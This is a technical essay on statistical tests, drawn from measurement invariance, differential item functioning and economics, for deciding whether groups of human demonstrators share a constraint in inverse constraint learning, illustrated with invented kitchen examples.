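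The logit is the logarithm of the odds, ln(P / (1 − P)), so a logit of 0 means a probability of 50%, 1 means 73% and 2 means 88%. The discrimination a corresponds to a loading because it determines how steeply the probability rises with the trait. The intercept d determines how likely the response is when the trait is zero.

Psychologists have long regarded confirmatory factor analysis and item response theory as two ways to test whether measurements are comparable across groups. Reise, Widaman and Pugh (1993), in *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory*, used both to check whether mood ratings from Minnesota and China were comparable. Factor analysts usually start by letting all parameters differ between groups and then require equality for all items at once, whereas item response theorists start with all parameters equal and let them differ one item at a time.

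To allow for differential item functioning, Wallin and Huang add two terms for the second group:

logit P(Y = 1) = (a + γ)θ + d + δ

The groups then differ by δ + γθ on the logit scale at trait level θ. If γ is zero and δ is not, the difference is the same at every trait level, which is uniform DIF. In the question about the waiter's tip, for example, being a language learner divided the odds of a correct answer by 2.67 for strong and weak pupils alike.

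If γ is not zero, the difference depends on the trait, and the DIF is non-uniform. For example, an item might have a = 1 and d = 0 in one group and a = 0.5 and d = 0 in the other. At a trait of 0, the response probability is 50% in both groups. At a trait of 2, the probabilities are 88% and 73%, and at −2 they are 12% and 27%, so the difference reverses direction. The curves can also cross outside the range where most people fall. With γ = −0.25 and δ = −1, they cross at a trait of −4, where there is hardly anyone.

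D'Urso and colleagues connect these terms to the levels of invariance. Uniform DIF corresponds to a failure of scalar invariance, and non-uniform DIF to a failure of metric invariance. They also give the conversion between the two models, in which the discrimination is the loading divided by the standard deviation of the error:

a = λ / σ

With yes-or-no responses, the data determine only the ratio in this conversion, so a low value of a in one group can mean that the trait matters less there or that people there respond more erratically. Tse, Lai and Zhang (2023) show in *Does strict invariance matter?* that if the analyst lets the error variances differ between groups, requiring equal loadings doesn't restrict the model further, so the metric level can't be tested separately from the configural one. Comparing average traits then also requires equal error variances in at least some items.

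Tse and colleagues illustrate this with simulated yes-or-no answers from 1,000 people to seven questions. The true difference between the groups was 0.2, and three of the questions had noisier answers in one group. A model with equal loadings and thresholds across groups but free error variances estimated the difference at 0.26, with a practically uninformative confidence interval from −0.54 to 1.12. Also setting the error variances of the other four questions equal across groups narrowed the interval to between 0.04 and 0.76, which at least excludes zero.

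The ordinary logistic model avoids the difficulty by assuming that the errors have the same spread in every group. That assumption makes a and d comparable, but the responses alone can't confirm it.

### From questions to situations

The logistic model carries over to demonstrators with one addition, a term for the payoff. This is an adaptation, not a published model. With tempting situations as the items and refraining as the response, it becomes

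logit P(refrain) = aθ + d − βr

Here θ is the demonstrator's general caution, r is the gain from crossing, for example in minutes saved, and β is how much each minute saved adds to the temptation to cross. Each kind of situation has its own a and d, and both may differ between groups.

The payoff term follows from the route model that Scobee and Sastry used, in which the probability of a trajectory is proportional to exp(reward). If crossing earns r more than refraining but carries a penalty k, the odds of refraining are exp(k − r), so the logit is k − r. In the adaptation, aθ + d replaces k, and β converts minutes into units of reward.

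The model also gives a natural definition of a person's limit, which is the payoff at which she crosses half the time:

r* = (aθ + d) / β

For tall stacks of plates, let a = 1, d = 2 and β = 0.5. Someone of average caution (θ = 0) then has a limit of four minutes. She refrains 82% of the time if a tall stack saves one minute, but only 12% of the time if it saves eight.

Fitting the model requires recordings of the same kind of situation with different payoffs. If tall stacks always saved four minutes, d and βr would always appear as a single sum, so nobody could tell a strict rule from a weak temptation. The recordings must also include real opportunities to cross the limit.

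The levels of invariance then have fairly concrete meanings.

| Level | What the groups share | What an engineer can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which situations count as dangerous | Nothing yet |
| Metric | Also how strongly caution governs each situation (a) | How caution relates to other things, such as years of experience |
| Scalar | Also how readily people refrain at equal caution (d) | Average caution, if the errors are also comparable |
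| Strict | Also how erratic people are | Raw counts of crossings |

Suppose half the households have a gas stove and the other half have a hob that switches itself off. With the gas stove, careful people stay near a simmering pan and careless people wander away. With the automatic hob, everyone wanders away because it is safe to do so. Whether people stay near the pan shows how cautious they are in the first group but not in the second, so configural invariance fails.

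Metric invariance can fail when only one group has been trained in a behavior. If a restaurant trains its cooks to carry small stacks, careful and careless cooks will both do so, and caution will hardly affect how high they stack. At home, stack height may depend entirely on caution. The value of *a* for tall stacks is then lower in the restaurant, even though both groups see a tall stack as dangerous.

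Scalar invariance fails in the case of the kosher cook, because d for the meat knife near the cheese is higher in her group.

The strict level matters to an engineer who only counts violations. Tse and colleagues simulated pairs of groups with the same average trait and compared their raw scores on ten yes-or-no items. When three of the items were noisier in one group, the comparison showed a difference in up to 18% of the datasets, instead of the expected 5%. Similarly, a household that toddlers constantly interrupt in the kitchen could seem less careful than it is.

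### Passing the test with different limits

Measurement invariance makes scores comparable, and Leitgöb and colleagues warn against confusing this with equal scores. For example, the questions measured the same traits in the boys and girls by the CFI criterion, but in the scalar model the girls' averages were 0.18 lower on identity and 0.23 lower on self-efficacy.

So two groups of demonstrators can pass the test at the scalar level and still have different limits. The table shows three invented groups. For simplicity, everyone within a group is equally cautious, and β is 0.5 per minute. The careful households have θ = 1 and the relaxed households have θ = −1, with the same a and d. The kosher households are as cautious as the careful ones, but their d for the meat knife is 6 instead of 1. The other households also have some reason to avoid that knife, since it may carry germs. Each cell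 gives the share of occasions on which people refrain when crossing would save four minutes, followed by their limit.

| Situation | Careful | Relaxed | Kosher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tall stack (a = 1, d = 2) | 73%, 6 minutes | 27%, 2 minutes | 73%, 6 minutes |
| Unattended pan (a = 2, d = 3) | 95%, 10 minutes | 27%, 2 minutes | 95%, 10 minutes |
| Meat knife near cheese (a = 0.5, d = 1 or 6) | 38%, 3 minutes | 18%, 1 minute | 99%, 13 minutes |

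The careful and the relaxed households satisfy every level of invariance. If someone in a relaxed household had a caution of 1, she would behave exactly like someone in a careful household. But the two groups have different limits in all three situations. The careful and the kosher households fail the test because of the knife, although they agree completely about stacks and pans. An engineer who took a pass as proof of a shared constraint would therefore pool the careful households with the relaxed ones and separate them from the kosher ones.

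The careful and relaxed households differ only in their level of caution. This kind of difference is called impact, and psychologists designed the tests to disregard it. But impact matters as much as any other disagreement when a robot has to learn a single limit, so households share a constraint only if they have the same a, d and level of caution.

These conditions apply to the whole set of situations. In a single situation, differences in d and caution can cancel out. If the relaxed households had d = 2 for the knife, their limit would be (−0.5 + 2) / 0.5 = 3 minutes, the same as the careful households' limit, even though the item has DIF. If this happened in every situation, the two groups would behave identically, and no data could distinguish them from groups with equal d and equal caution. Wallin and Huang describe this ambiguity between impact and DIF, which is the reason for using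 anchors.

Taken literally, the shared-constraint assumption requires every demonstrator to be equally cautious, so equal group averages aren't enough either. Variation within a group matters for the programs that forbid only what nobody does, because their result depends on the most permissive person in the recordings, and a group whose members vary more is likely to include someone more permissive.

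Sühr and colleagues define a loading as the covariance of the response with the trait, divided by the variance of the trait. If everyone were equally cautious, as in the literal version, both would be zero and the loading would be undefined. Knowing whether someone refrained from tall stacks would not help us predict whether she watched the stove, after accounting for the payoffs. This is the baseline model in the CFI, in which all responses are unrelated.

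An engineer can use this as a first check before comparing groups. If people who avoid tall stacks also tend to stay near the stove, some demonstrators are probably more cautious than others, and the shared-constraint assumption is doubtful even within one group. The pattern could also arise because some people are in more of a hurry, which is a difference in goals. Finding no pattern is weaker evidence that the constraints are shared, because people might have private limits that follow no common trait. For example, one person might dislike tall stacks and another might never leave a pan. Several recordings of the same person would reveal such limits, because her choices in one kind of situation would be more consistent than chance.

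The adaptation suits soft limits better than hard ones. A kosher cook wouldn't use the meat knife to save an hour, but in the table her probability of using it reaches 50% when it saves 13 minutes. With any finite d, a large enough payoff makes crossing the limit likely. If a group refrains on every recorded occasion, a larger d always fits better, so the estimate has no upper bound. An analyst would have to cap the estimate, or take the situation out of the model and treat it as a hard constraint.

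Passing the test is useful even when the groups have different limits, because an engineer can then estimate a and d from all the households together. This eases the data shortage that motivates pooling. Each household then needs only one more number, its caution. A new household that refrains from 27% of tall stacks when they save four minutes has a caution of about −1. The model then predicts that the household will leave the meat knife alone 18% of the time, even if the recordings show no knives.

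For a kosher household, the same calculation would use the household's stacks and pans to predict that the household leaves the knife alone 38% of the time, but the true figure is 99%. The test for scalar invariance can catch this error as long as some of the recordings from kosher households include the knife and the cheese.

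## Testing for a shared constraint when the groups are known

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether the same constraint fits two groups of households. She has recordings from both groups, and she knows which household made each recording and the rewards each group gets from its actions. If she had to guess the rewards, she could mistake a difference in goals for a difference in constraints. The test described here adapts and combines published methods from educational testing and economics.

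### Fitting one constraint and then two

The engineer fits two models to the same recordings. Both models give each group its own reward. The shared model has one set of forbidden cells C for everybody, while the separate model has a set C_g for each group g. The shared model is the one that Shah and colleagues use, except that group membership is known instead of inferred. The separate model uses the same formula with C_g in place of C.

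The likelihood-ratio statistic compares how well the two models fit:

T = 2 · (log-likelihood of the separate model − log-likelihood of the shared model)

In the room with four equally short routes, A and B made ten trips each. These trips are about 315 times as probable under a shared ban on cell 2 as under no ban, and about 1,050,000 times as probable under separate bans. The second number is about 3,325 times the first, so T = 2 · ln(3,325) = 16.2.

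For soft limits, the engineer can make the same comparison with the logistic model of refraining. The shared model uses the same intercepts and average caution for both groups, while the separate model lets them differ.

Both models need group-specific rewards. If the shared model also forced the groups to have the same reward, T would be large for a walker who likes grass and a walker who likes rocks, even if both avoided the same water.

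The closest published precedent doesn't make this allowance. Otsu, Pesendorfer and Takahashi (2016), in *Pooling data across markets in dynamic Markov games*, developed tests of whether economists can pool data on firms' decisions from different markets. The framework also covers single decision-makers, so it applies to people in kitchens. One of the tests estimates the probability of each action in each state, first for every market j separately and then for all markets together, and compares them:

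T = 2 · Σ n_j(s) · p_j(a | s) · ln( p_j(a | s) / p(a | s) )

The sum runs over all markets, states and actions, and n_j(s) is how often market j was in state s. This is also a likelihood-ratio statistic, but it tests whether the groups behave alike, which is a stronger requirement than sharing a constraint. Otsu and colleagues point out that a rejection may mean the markets are different games, or that the model leaves out something that differs between them. In a kitchen, a rejection may only mean that one household is in more of a hurry.

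The separate model also has to describe each group reasonably well before a comparison means much. *Improving measurement-invariance assessments* (2016) criticises researchers who skip this check, and warns that the model may misrepresent what lies behind both groups' answers in the same way. In its example, a survey of 648 British and 823 American workers, a model with three latent traits behind twelve questions fitted very poorly (chi-square of 448 with 102 degrees of freedom) before any loadings were required to be equal.

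A similar error could occur with stacks of plates. If tall stacks hurt everyone's wrists and the reward leaves this out, both groups will seem to obey the same limit on stack height, and the test will indicate a shared constraint that neither group has. One way to look for such errors is to simulate trips from the fitted model and compare them with the recordings on something the program didn't use, such as how often people put a stack down to rest.

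### Comparing like with like

Suppose the constraint forbids leaving a simmering pan unattended. Each group had 200 chances to violate it, and group A did so 16 times and group B 34 times. If both groups had the same probability of violating it, the best estimate of that probability would be 50/400, or 12.5%. Comparing this shared rate with separate rates of 8% and 17% gives T = 7.6. Separate rates add one parameter, and chance alone would produce a value at least this large about six times in a thousand (p ≈ 0.006), so group B looks clearly more careless.

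But the chances weren't equally tempting. Leaving the pan would sometimes have saved two minutes and sometimes eight. A mostly had two-minute chances, and B mostly had eight-minute ones.

| Payoff | A left the pan | B left the pan |
|---|---|---|
| Low (2 minutes) | 8 of 160 (5%) | 2 of 40 (5%) |
| High (8 minutes) | 8 of 40 (20%) | 32 of 160 (20%) |
| All chances | 16 of 200 (8%) | 34 of 200 (17%) |

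The groups behave identically at each payoff, so if the engineer computes T within each row and adds up the results, she gets exactly zero. The totals differed only because the groups faced strong temptations at different rates.

The Mantel-Haenszel test does this kind of matching for a single item. Mantel and Haenszel introduced it in biostatistics in 1959, and Holland and Thayer brought it to test questions in 1988. The analyst divides the data into layers of comparable cases, which for test questions are usually pupils with the same total score. For the pan, the layers are the two payoffs. In layer k, let aₖ and bₖ be the number of times A crossed and refrained, cₖ and dₖ the same for B, and nₖ the total. The test combines the layers into one odds ratio:

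α = Σ (aₖ · dₖ / nₖ) / Σ (bₖ · cₖ / nₖ)

A value of 1 means that, on balance, the groups have equal odds of crossing when the payoff is the same. Here the numerator and denominator are both 1.52 + 5.12, so α = 1.

To test whether α differs from 1 by more than chance, the analyst compares A's crossings with the number expected if the groups were alike. In the low layer there were 10 crossings in 200 chances, and A had 160 of those chances, so the expected number is 8. In the high layer it's also 8. With Eₖ for the expected number and Vₖ for its variance, the statistic is

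χ² = ( |Σ (aₖ − Eₖ)| − 0.5 )² / Σ Vₖ

The 0.5 is a small correction for counts being whole numbers. For the pan, the statistic is 0.04, which comes entirely from that correction.

Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková (2026) stress in *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* that analysts should also consider the size of a difference. The Educational Testing Service multiplies the logarithm of α by −2.35 and classes the absolute value as negligible below 1 and large at 1.5 or above. A large difference therefore begins at an odds ratio of about 1.9, as when one group crosses half the time and the other 35% of the time. The pan scores 2.0, a large difference, without matching and 0 with matching.

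### When equal totals hide a difference

Matching can also reveal a difference. Suppose each group instead had 100 chances of each kind:

| Payoff | A left the pan | B left the pan |
|---|---|---|
| Low (2 minutes) | 5 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| High (8 minutes) | 20 of 100 | 15 of 100 |
| All chances | 25 of 200 | 25 of 200 |

The totals are the same, so comparing them gives T = 0. The Mantel-Haenszel test also fails to detect the difference between the groups. B crosses more at the low payoff and A crosses more at the high one, and these differences cancel exactly in the combined odds ratio, giving α = 1 again. Cichrová and colleagues describe the test as designed mainly for uniform DIF, where the same group is ahead in every layer.

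Logistic regression can pick up this pattern. With r for the payoff (0 for low, 1 for high) and G for the group (0 for A, 1 for B), the model is

logit P(cross) = b₀ + b₁r + b₂G + b₃rG

The coefficient b₂ shifts B's odds by the same factor at every payoff, and b₃ lets that factor change with the payoff. The analyst fits the model with and without these terms and compares the likelihoods. Dropping b₃ tests for non-uniform differences. If b₃ isn't needed, dropping b₂ then tests for uniform ones. Dropping both at once tests for either kind.

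In the table, the high payoff multiplies A's odds of leaving the pan by 4.75 but B's by only 1.59. The estimate of b₃, −1.10, is the logarithm of the ratio of B's factor to A's. B's decisions depend much less than A's on how much time there is to save. This could mean that B follows a habit while A weighs up each case, or that B values saved time less, which would be a difference in goals rather than constraints.

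The difference could also be due to random variation. Dropping b₃ gives T = 2.7 with one degree of freedom (p ≈ 0.10), and dropping both terms gives the same T with two degrees of freedom (p ≈ 0.26), so 400 recorded chances aren't enough to establish the difference. If these were the true rates, the engineer would need roughly 290 chances of each kind per group to have an 80% probability of detecting the difference with the test of b₃. In the first example, the totals showed a significant difference that didn't exist, but here they show no sign of one that may well be real, and the matched data provide only weak evidence of it.

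### Finding the situation that differs

If the overall comparison rejects the shared constraint, the engineer can then find which situations are responsible by running one of the single-item tests on each kind, such as stacks, pans or knives. The result depends on what she matches on.

Matching people only on payoff makes the test flag every situation in which the groups have different limits, which is what's needed to decide whether one constraint fits everybody. Also matching them on general caution makes the test flag only the situations that caution doesn't explain, such as the case of the kosher cooks' meat knife.

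Matching people on caution requires estimating it, usually with the rest score. Here, that would be the share of all other situations in which the person refrained, ideally adjusted for payoff. Wallin and Huang warn that problems in those other situations can still distort the score, even though it leaves out the situation under study. They give an example of five test questions with group differences of 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8 on the logit scale. If the analyst wrongly takes the fifth question as the anchor, the differences become −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2 and 0, which predict exactly the same answers as the original differences.

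For example, an engineer who set her scale by the meat knife would conclude that kosher cooks are very cautious but oddly careless with stacks and pans.

Testing many situations also produces false alarms. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level and no real differences, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the level by the number of tests, so each situation would need p below 0.0025. This keeps the overall risk below 5%, but it's stricter than necessary when the situations are related.

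Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, used simulation instead. They tested whether language models from different developers respond differently to the same harmful requests when their overall tendency to refuse is equal. With 398 requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, uncorrected tests would have produced about 20 false alarms. They simulated 5,000 datasets in which the developer made no difference, recorded the largest Mantel-Haenszel statistic in each, and set the cutoff at the value that only 5% of these maxima exceeded. An engineer could do the same with situations in place of requests.

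When Stewart and colleagues matched models on one overall refusal score, 13 requests functioned differently for the 21 OpenAI models and the 11 Anthropic models. Only one request still did when they scored direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text separately. The single score may have mixed different abilities together. But they caution that the narrower scores come from the same requests being tested and can hide real differences between developers. Similarly, if an engineer matched people in a kitchen on their caution with knives, the kosher cooks would be compared only with other people who avoid the meat knife, and the difference would disappear.

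### Where the p-values come from

For the pan, the engineer could look up T in a table of the chi-square distribution. The chi-square approximation comes from a 1938 theorem by Samuel Wilks and holds only under certain conditions, which Brazzale and Mameli (2022) list in *Likelihood Asymptotics in Nonregular Settings*. Two of them are that the parameter must not determine which data are possible and that its true value must not lie at the edge of the permitted range.

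A hard constraint breaks the first condition, because forbidding a cell makes some trajectories impossible. Brazzale and Mameli illustrate the problem with random waiting times that all include the same unknown minimum. No observation can be shorter than that minimum, just as no permitted trip can enter a forbidden cell. According to the table for one parameter, T should exceed 3.84 in 5% of samples when the hypothesis is true, but here T follows a different distribution and exceeds 3.84 about 15% of the time.

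Breaking the second condition can make the test reject too rarely. Suppose a penalty can't be negative and its true value is zero. According to *Likelihood-Based Confidence Curves for Bounded Parameters* (2026), T is then exactly zero half the time and follows the usual distribution the other half. The ordinary 5% cutoff would reject in only 2.5% of samples. The engineer therefore can't fix the table by raising every cutoff a little.

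She can instead simulate what T would look like if the constraint were shared:

1. Fit the shared model, with each group's own reward.
2. Simulate new recordings from it, with the same number of people, tasks and trips as in the real data.
3. Fit both models to the simulated recordings and compute T.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The p-value is the share of simulated datasets in which T is at least as large as in the real data.

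The room with four routes is small enough to work out the distribution of T exactly. Under the fitted shared model, cell 2 is forbidden and each trip goes through cell 1, 3 or 4 with equal probability. In about 90% of simulated datasets, both people use all three cells and T is zero. In nearly all the rest, one person by chance never uses one of the permitted cells in ten trips, so the separate model forbids that cell for that person and T is 8.1. T reaches 16.2 in about 2 datasets out of 1,000, mostly when the two people miss different cells.

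So the p-value is about 0.002, and A and B very probably have different constraints, provided all four routes were equally attractive to both. A chi-square table with two degrees of freedom, one for each extra ban, would have given 0.0003. Using that table would also wrongly reject a shared constraint about 10% of the time instead of 5%.

Simulation can also mislead, because the fitted model may be wrong. Suppose neither group ever left the pan in 40 opportunities. The fitted probability of leaving is zero, so no simulated household ever leaves it either, and the simulation can't show how much T would vary if people left it occasionally. Yet someone who leaves the pan 5% of the time has a 13% chance of never leaving it in 40 opportunities. *Bootstrap Diagnostic Tests* (2025) examines the same problem for an average that can't be negative. When the true average is at or near zero, the simulated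 distribution doesn't reliably match the correct one. One precaution is to repeat the simulation with several small probabilities of leaving that are also compatible with the data, and to report the largest p-value.

Sparse data cause similar trouble and have led economists to opposite conclusions. Otsu and colleagues applied their tests to yearly production capacity in 23 regional markets of the American cement industry. With simulated p-values, they rejected the hypothesis that the markets behaved alike before 1990 (p = 0.01). Bugni, Bunting and Ura (2020), in *Testing homogeneity in dynamic discrete games in finite samples*, computed the same two statistics from the same data but calculated the p-values differently. They got 0.21 and 0.12, too high to reject the hypothesis at the usual levels.

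To see which method to trust, Bugni and colleagues simulated industries in which all markets behaved alike. With capacity divided into 50 levels, as in the real study, the earlier method rejected in 23% to 26% of cases instead of the intended 5%, while theirs rejected in just under 6%. They suggest that the earlier method needs long records, and 19 years is short when there are 50 levels, so the original rejection is rather doubtful. An engineer can run a similar check by simulating households that share a constraint and counting how often her whole procedure rejects the hypothesis that they share it.

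### Shuffling labels and counting people

Bugni and colleagues use a careful version of a popular shortcut, shuffling the data. In the simplest form, the engineer randomly reassigns the labels A and B to the recordings many times and counts how often T is at least as large as it was with the real labels. This requires no model, but it works only if, under a shared constraint, it makes no difference who made which recording.

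The choice between shuffling labels and simulating from the shared model matters when the groups have different rewards or face different payoffs. Shuffling all 400 labels in the first pan example gives a p-value of about 0.01, although the two groups behave identically at each payoff. Shuffling separately within the low and the high payoffs would solve that problem. Bugni and colleagues do something similar by rearranging the data only where the surrounding states match. But if minutes are worth more to one group, its members will leave the pan more often even at the same payoff and with the same limit. A shuffling test would then give evidence against a shared constraint. Simulating from the shared model avoids this because each group keeps its own reward.

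Treating every chance or trip as a separate piece of evidence is also a problem because twenty decisions by one person aren't independent. A careless person tends to be careless again. Scobee and Sastry assume that demonstrations are independent when they multiply their probabilities, and the calculations for the pan make the same assumption about chances. Stewart and colleagues mention a similar concern about language models, since models from one developer share training methods, which may exaggerate the differences between developers.

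Suppose each group's 200 chances came from ten people with 20 chances each, and the correlation between two decisions by the same person is 0.1. A standard correction divides the statistic by 1 + 19 · 0.1 = 2.9. Correcting for even this weak correlation reduces T for the unmatched totals from 7.6 to 2.6 and raises its p-value from 0.006 to about 0.11.

In a simulation, the engineer can account for differences between people by giving each simulated person their own level of caution, drawn from the spread in the real data. Multilevel models build this spread into the fit. If she shuffles group labels, she should keep all of each person's recordings together. None of these methods works with only one person in each group. Ten trips each are enough to show that A and B have different constraints, but not that their countries do.

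### Showing that a constraint is shared

A finding of no significant difference is not enough to justify pooling the data, because a small study will usually produce that result whether or not the groups share a constraint. Otsu and colleagues therefore treat a non-rejection only as supporting evidence. In another simulation by Bugni and colleagues, about half of the markets changed their behaviour halfway through. With 50 capacity levels, their test detected this in only 36% or 22% of cases, depending on the statistic.

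Unlike an ordinary test of difference, an equivalence test requires evidence that the groups are similar. The engineer first states a margin, the largest difference she is willing to ignore. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least that large. She can reject it if a 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin, which corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level.

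In the first pan example, A and B left the pan at the same rate at each payoff, so the estimated differences are zero. The groups still fail an equivalence test with a margin of five percentage points, because the 90% interval runs from about −6 to +6 points at the low payoff and from −12 to +12 at the high one. The data are compatible with no difference, but also with one group crossing in 15% of high-payoff chances and the other in 25%.

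Passing takes far more data. If both groups truly cross 20% of the time, the engineer needs about 1,100 high-payoff chances per group for an 80% probability of passing. If the true rate is 5%, she needs about 325. Both figures assume the chances are independent, so she would need more if each person contributed several recordings.

The margin should depend on what a crossing can lead to, and the engineer should choose it before seeing the results. A margin of five percentage points may be fine if a crossing means a chipped plate. But if one group crosses 1% of the time, the same margin would allow the other to cross six times as often. For rare and dangerous actions, it makes more sense to limit the ratio of the two rates, or to limit how often either group crosses.

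The second option leads to a simple question about hard constraints: how long does the engineer have to watch someone who never crosses before she can believe that there is a rule? If a person crosses with probability q at each chance, the probability of seeing at least one crossing in n chances is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

The engineer needs 59 chances without a crossing to rule out a 5% habit (q = 5%) with 95% confidence. For a 1% habit, she needs 299. If people differ, these numbers apply to each person separately.

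The engineer can shorten the wait by recording situations where breaking the constraint would save more time. In the first example, people left the pan 5% of the time when it saved two minutes and 20% of the time when it saved eight. To be 95% sure of seeing such a person leave the pan at least once, the engineer needs to record 59 chances when leaving saves two minutes, but only 14 when it saves eight.

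## Telling a different constraint from a different goal

The tests described so far depend on knowledge that the engineer can't get from the recordings. She has to know what each group gains from its actions. To separate general caution from particular rules, she also has to know of at least one kind of situation that works the same way in both groups. Without this knowledge, several explanations fit the recordings equally well, and more recordings of the same kind won't show which is right.

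### Caution or a particular rule

Take the logistic model of refraining, and let group B's intercept for one kind of situation differ from group A's by δ:

logit P(refrain) = aθ + d + δ − βr

Now suppose that everyone in B is more cautious than this by an amount c, and that δ is smaller by ac to compensate. Then

a(θ + c) + d + (δ − ac) − βr = aθ + d + δ − βr

c cancels, so both versions predict the same behaviour at every payoff. Wallin and Huang derive this for test questions, and it explains why their five questions look so different after a wrong choice of anchor. The table applies their numbers to a kitchen example, with a = 1 throughout. B is actually as cautious as A on average but has stricter rules about chopping boards and knives.

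| Situation | True difference in intercept | Difference with the knife as anchor | Difference in behaviour, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tall stack | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Unattended pan | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Wet floor | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Shared chopping board | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| Meat knife near cheese | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

With the knife as anchor, B's average caution comes out 0.8 higher. The last column is the third column with 0.8 added to each number, so the engineer could not detect the mistake from any recording. If a can also differ between the groups, she could stretch B's caution scale as well as shift it, so she must fix both its unit and its zero point.

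The limits don't depend on the choice of anchor, because the payoff at which someone in B crosses half the time is (aθ + d + δ) / β in both versions. The engineer can therefore still see that the groups differ over knives and agree about stacks. But she may mispredict what B would do in situations that are missing from its recordings. Suppose the average person in A leaves hot oil unattended half the time, and B has no special rule about oil. The average person in B would then also refrain 50% of the time, but with the knife as anchor she would predict 69%.

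Comparisons between two situations don't depend on the anchor either. The knife's difference exceeds the stack's by 0.8 in both columns. Wallin and Huang point out that such a contrast shows two items work differently relative to each other, but not which one is responsible.

### A limit or a preference

Unknown goals cause a similar problem, but this one does affect the limits. In the route model, the logit of refraining is k − g, where g is the gain from crossing and k is the penalty for it, so adding the same number to both leaves the probability of refraining unchanged. Someone who refrains from tall stacks 88% of the time has k − g = 2. She may gain 1 from a tall stack and have a penalty of 3, or she may have no limit (k = 0) and lose 2 because tall stacks hurt her wrists (g = −2).

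The same trade is possible for whole policies. With λ as a price per unit of cost, and δ once more as the limit on expected cost,

J(π, r) − λ · (J(π, c) − δ) = J(π, r − λc) + λδ

The term λδ is the same for every policy, so the best policy for the reward r with the penalty λc is also the best for the reward r − λc with no constraint.

A cap on cost often has the same effect as such a price. Suppose working faster saves time but chips plates. Accepting one chipped plate a month saves 30 minutes, a second saves another 20, a third another 10 and a fourth another 4. One household allows itself two chipped plates a month. Another sets no limit but counts each chipped plate as a loss of 15 minutes. Both work just fast enough to chip two plates, so their recordings look identical.

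*Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) proves that, for a broad class of cost functions, learning a constraint is a special case of learning a reward. In the paper's experiments, a simpler method based on this result performed at least as well as earlier methods that solve a constrained problem at every step.

The equivalence has exceptions. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which no weighted sum of rewards leads to the right policy. Lindner and colleagues describe a very small case with two actions, each allowed at most half the time. The only permitted policy is to choose each with probability one half. A reward without a constraint can make the two actions equally good, but then always choosing the same one is just as good, and that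 breaks a limit.

For most recordings, though, the ambiguity remains, so the method in *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* takes the reward as given. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this as the general practice, along with preferring the smallest set of constraints that explains the data. This gives a definite answer, but only if the assumed reward is right.

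Liu and colleagues warn that inferring rewards and constraints together makes the ambiguity considerably worse. One method they review, by Jang and colleagues (2023), separates a reward for each task from a remainder that doesn't depend on the task, and treats the remainder as the constraint. A lasting preference would presumably end up in that remainder too. For example, someone who hates the noise of a blender avoids it whatever she is cooking, so the method could mistake her dislike for a rule against using blenders.

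The distinction matters once the robot works somewhere else. In a restaurant, working faster might save three times as much time, so the four chipped plates would save 90, 60, 30 and 12 minutes. A robot that had learned the cap would still chip two plates a month, but one that had learned to treat each chipped plate as a loss of 15 minutes would chip three. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches in general. Building the constraint into the reward takes fewer samples, but the corrected reward may not keep the policy safe in a new environment. Transferring the constraint itself largely avoids this problem.

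### Skill, knowledge and opportunity

People with the same goals and limits may still behave differently because some are more skilful. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* uses the example of a car driving through a forest. The true constraint is to avoid hitting trees, but a safe driver also avoids every state from which a crash is inevitable, such as being two metres from a tree at full speed. The paper proves that avoiding the trees and avoiding all of these states lead to the same best policies. Safe demonstrations therefore fit both constraints equally well, and inverse constraint learning recovers the larger set of states.

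The size of that set depends on the car and, if we count reaction time as part of the dynamics, on the driver. At 10 metres per second, with brakes that slow the car by 5 metres per second every second, stopping takes 10 metres. A driver who reacts in half a second needs another 5 metres, and one who reacts in a second and a half needs another 15. The program would learn that, at that speed, the first driver must not be heading straight at a tree less than 15 metres away, and the second must not be heading straight at one less than 25 metres away. This looks like a difference in limits, although both drivers only want to avoid the tree. A robot that reacts faster than both drivers wouldn't need to copy either distance.

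Differences in knowledge of the danger can have the same effect. Someone who doesn't know that a hot glass dish can shatter in cold water may rinse one straight out of the oven, even if she wants to avoid breaking dishes as much as anyone does. In the logistic model, her group would have a lower intercept for this situation, which is DIF. The engineer can check for this by telling everyone about the danger and recording them again. If the difference disappears, it was probably due to knowledge.

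Finally, people can only show their limits when they have an opportunity to cross them. Matching on payoff corrects for groups that face strong temptations at different rates, but not for temptations that one group never faces. For example, recordings of a household with four plates can't show whether its members would avoid stacks of twelve. Careful people may also avoid temptation in advance, such as by switching off the stove before they make a phone call, so the people with the firmest limits may have the fewest recorded opportunities to cross them.

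### When the data determine the constraint

Even with known rewards and equal skill, recovering a constraint exactly is demanding. Kim and colleagues give a condition under which only one cost function fits the data, apart from its scale. It relies on the fact that two points determine a line. Suppose the cost is a weighted sum of tall stacks and unattended minutes, with unknown weights w₁ and w₂. A person averages 4 stacks and 1 minute in one task, and 2 stacks and 2 minutes in another. If she goes right up to the same limit in both tasks, the two costs must be equal:

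4w₁ + w₂ = 2w₁ + 2w₂, so w₂ = 2w₁

An unattended minute therefore costs as much as two tall stacks. A single task would have fitted any pair of weights.

The calculation fails if she doesn't reach the limit. For example, if she had little reason to take risks in the second task and stopped at 2 stacks and 1 minute, setting the costs equal would give w₁ = 0, as though tall stacks were harmless.

In the general case, every combination of state and action has its own weight, which is why a 10-by-10 grid requires 400 expert policies. Each policy must be the best one for its task, and none may be a blend of the others. Each must also go right up to the constraint's limit, so that the expert would have earned more reward without the constraint. Kim and colleagues call these assumptions "quite strong". Recovering the constraints of two groups separately would require 800 such policies.

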